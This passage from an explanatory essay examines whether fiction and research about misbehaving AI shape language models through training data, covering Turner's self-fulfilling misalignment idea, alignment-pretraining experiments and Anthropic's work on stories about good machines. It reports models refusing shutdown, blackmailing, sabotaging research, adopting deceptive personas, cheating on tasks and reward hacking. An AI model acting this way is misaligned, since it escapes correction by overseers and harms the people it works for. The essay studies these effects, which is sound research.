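Firms might well have filed the same patents anyway. The series often takes its technologies from the news, so an episode and a rise in filings could have the same cause. Developing an invention and writing the application take time, so any change soon after a broadcast probably involved work already under way. And if researchers make enough comparisons, a few will look significant by chance.

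### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Stories can affect a large language model without inspiring anyone, because developers include them in the training text. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, warned that this could be dangerous. His worry is that models learn misalignment partly from text that predicts it:

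1. In pretraining, a model learns to continue a piece of writing the way similar writing usually continues.
2. In much of what people have written about powerful AI, from *2001* to research papers on AI safety, the AI deceives people or resists being switched off.
3. Developers then tell the model that it is an AI. If it meets a situation like the ones in those texts, the most likely continuation may be that it does the same.

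A model can also act on a description of a behavior without having seen an example of it. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on text stating that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it replied in German.

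Something similar seems to have happened with a real product, Claude 4. According to Transformer, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI during training. The persona came from Anthropic's own research, probably because Claude's training text included published transcripts of the experiments. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove it. This is good evidence for Turner's mechanism, but the text responsible was research, not fiction. Turner told Transformer that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

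The most direct evidence about a published novel comes from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). The researchers asked a language model with 52 billion parameters to consent to being shut down. It refused, and wrote that it enjoyed living and learning. They then used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if training had given slightly more weight to a particular passage. One of the most influential passages came from Clarke's sequel to *2001*. In that passage, HAL says how much it enjoys working with human beings, while a nervous crew member keeps his hand near the cutoff switch.

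The resemblance is striking, but the method only estimates the effect of a small change. The model might have refused even without the novel, since characters in all sorts of books say they want to go on living.

### Tice and colleagues' four models

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested Turner's idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For another, they used a filter to remove most discussion of AI, along with text about hostile non-human minds such as HAL. The filter flagged about 9% of the main training data.

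The other two models were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% new documents, which existing language models had written as news articles, textbook chapters, research papers, film summaries and science fiction. AI systems in dangerous situations chose the misaligned action in one set of documents and the aligned action in the other.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, inspired by a passage in *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers had written matching documents for the questions based on articles, but none for those based on textbooks. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

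| Training text | Articles, after pretraining | Textbooks, after pretraining | Articles, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Text about AI clearly made a difference, and adding good examples did much more than removing discussion of AI. The good examples worked even on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't just memorised the right answers. The bad examples had no effect on the textbook questions. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so a score of 45% may reflect confusion as much as any tendency to betray people.

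All four models then went through the same post-training. Surprisingly, the model with the misaligned examples ended up at 27%, better than the 35% of the model with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may remove bad behaviour more easily if a model was trained on a lot of it early on. But when they added the misaligned examples only near the end of pretraining, the rate after post-training was 45% or 46%.

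That difference in timing matters for fiction because old novels and magazine stories are probably scattered throughout a model's training text, which is more like the case that post-training corrected. The comparison between ordinary and filtered text is a better guide to the effect of what people have actually written. After post-training, the gap was 4 percentage points, or about 10 if the researchers first told the models that they were AI assistants.

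Even this gap can't be attributed to fiction specifically, because the filter removed news reports and safety research as well as stories. The researchers did only one training run for each mixture, so some of the differences may be luck. Their models were also too small to work as agents, so they only chose actions from a list and didn't carry them out.

In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues tried to improve a model's behaviour with fiction alone. They used 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a steadfast AI companion. The stories worked much less well than the documents about AI in dangerous situations. The researchers think one reason is that so much of a story is scenery, plot and other characters. The events in these stories probably also have little to do with whether a model should deceive its developers. Scenery, plot and other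 characters should also dilute the influence of stories about bad machines, though the experiment didn't test that.

### Anthropic's stories about good machines

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic blamed Claude's blackmail mainly on gaps in its safety training, but they also examined the habits from pretraining that it had fallen back on. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had shaped a character called Claude but had done less to change the model's predictions about how AI systems in general behave. The researchers thought those predictions most likely came from science fiction.

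They tried to change the expectations with more fiction:

1. They started with a model that had finished pretraining but not post-training.
2. They trained it on obviously fictional stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution. The stories came to about 14 million pieces of text.
3. They gave it some ordinary training in conversation.
4. They compared it with a model that had skipped the stories.

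The model with the stories misbehaved significantly less, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests.

In a larger experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution together with positive stories cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Because the model trained on both, the drop can't be attributed to the stories alone. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents already in use cut rates of misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. In these stories, the narrator describes what the AI is thinking as it keeps calm in a difficult conversation or sets a boundary. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure whether such details matter or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would work.

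It is unclear why stories helped here when the rewritten classics did so little. One possible reason is that Anthropic's models were much more capable. Another is that its stories were about how an AI should think and behave, while in the classics the AI was often a minor character.

Good stories could have reduced the blackmail whatever its cause, so their success doesn't prove that bad stories were responsible. To show that science fiction was the cause, Anthropic would have had to train a model without it and see whether the blackmail stopped.

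In public, the company was less careful and blamed internet text about evil AI, as Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reported. This explanation and the technical one could both be true, since the model could have learned the behaviour from the text and the gap in safety training could have failed to correct it. But the experiments provide much stronger evidence for the role of the gap than for the role of the text. In October, Silicon Canals (2026) corrected an earlier article that had presented internet science fiction as a proven cause.

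### Stories without machines, and a reply to Turner

Stories with no AI in them can change how a model behaves. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser is insulted and begins slipping harmful suggestions into friendly advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations with insulting users and in none with polite users. When none of the 6,000 stories contained sabotage, the rate with insulting users was 0.9%.

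The researchers also found that a model learns most from characters who resemble it. In another experiment, half the stories had a helpful character with one odd habit, and the other half had a dismissive character with a different one. The model picked up the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%.

If published fiction works the same way, HAL should be a worse influence than the Terminator, because HAL is polite and competent for most of the film. A treacherous human character, such as a butler in a detective novel, might be as bad an influence as either. But the researchers trained the models on a concentrated set of these stories after their main training, so a single novel among billions of documents should have far less effect.

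Critics told the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, that publishing the scenario might help to cause the disaster it describes. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining. Claude, for example, seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, though most people who write on the internet care less about it and most fictional robots have other interests. The piece also discusses an experiment in which documents claiming that Claude cheats on its tasks made a model more likely to cheat, but even simple post-training aimed at behaviour removed most of the effect. It describes the addition of one more story, *AI 2027*, as "a drop in the ocean".

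The point about one more story seems right, but the larger argument has a weakness. As a reader pointed out in a comment, a model may fall back on characters from pretraining when it meets a situation unlike anything in post-training. Anthropic later explained the blackmail in much the same way. Stories could therefore matter most in strange, high-stakes situations, which developers find hardest to prepare for.

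The group also noted that if bad stories can make models worse, good stories should make them better, and asked why the people worried about this weren't working on it. Tice and colleagues and Anthropic have since worked on it, with some success.

### How much credit a self-fulfilling forecast deserves

Turner noticed that many kinds of misbehaviour in real models match earlier predictions suspiciously well. Transformer reports that he considered three explanations: the writers may have been right, researchers may find what they expect because they don't look for anything else, or the predictions may have helped to cause the behaviour.

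Only the first would show much foresight. Suppose a writer with real insight into machines gets 60% of forecasts right, while a writer who is guessing gets 10% right. A forecast from the insightful writer is then six times as likely to come true, so a forecast that comes true is good evidence of insight.

Suppose that publishing a forecast has a 40% chance of bringing about an event that would not have happened otherwise. The insightful writer's success rate rises to 76%, which is the original 60% plus 40% of the remaining 40%. The guesser's rises to 46%, which is 10% plus 40% of the remaining 90%. The insightful writer is now only about 1.7 times as likely as the guesser to make a forecast that comes true, so a correct forecast is much weaker evidence that the writer's next one can be trusted.

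If a machine refuses to be switched off because it is imitating HAL, the forecast that a machine would refuse is still correct, and the refusal is no less dangerous. But the refusal is weaker evidence that Clarke and Kubrick understood something about machines in general.

How much to discount a successful forecast depends on the claim. Forecasts of what a language model writes when someone threatens to shut it down should be discounted heavily, because the model's training text is full of examples. The claim that machines will pursue a goal in ways their makers never wanted should be discounted less, because machines that were never trained on text do this too. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to ignore the race and circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets again and again. It kept crashing and catching fire, but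 still scored about 20% more than human players.

Leinster's 1946 forecast that children would get a machine to do their homework probably deserves full credit, since few children would have needed his story to give them the idea.

The best test of claims about how language models behave would be a capable model trained on text without those predictions. The filtered model that Tice and colleagues trained is a first step. After pretraining, it still chose the misaligned action on 31% of the article questions, but a small model can choose badly just because it doesn't understand the question.

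A story can also prevent what it describes, so a warning that works can look like a failed forecast. In June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer that nearly starts a nuclear war. He asked his most senior general whether anything like that could happen. A week later the general told him the problem was much worse than he thought, and in 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. Experts had been giving similar warnings since the 1960s, and one of them had advised the screenwriters, so the film probably did more to speed up the directive than to supply the idea for it.

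*Colossus* raises the same problem. If governments never give a computer control of their missiles, the novel's main warning will never be tested, and it will be very hard to tell whether the novel influenced their decision.
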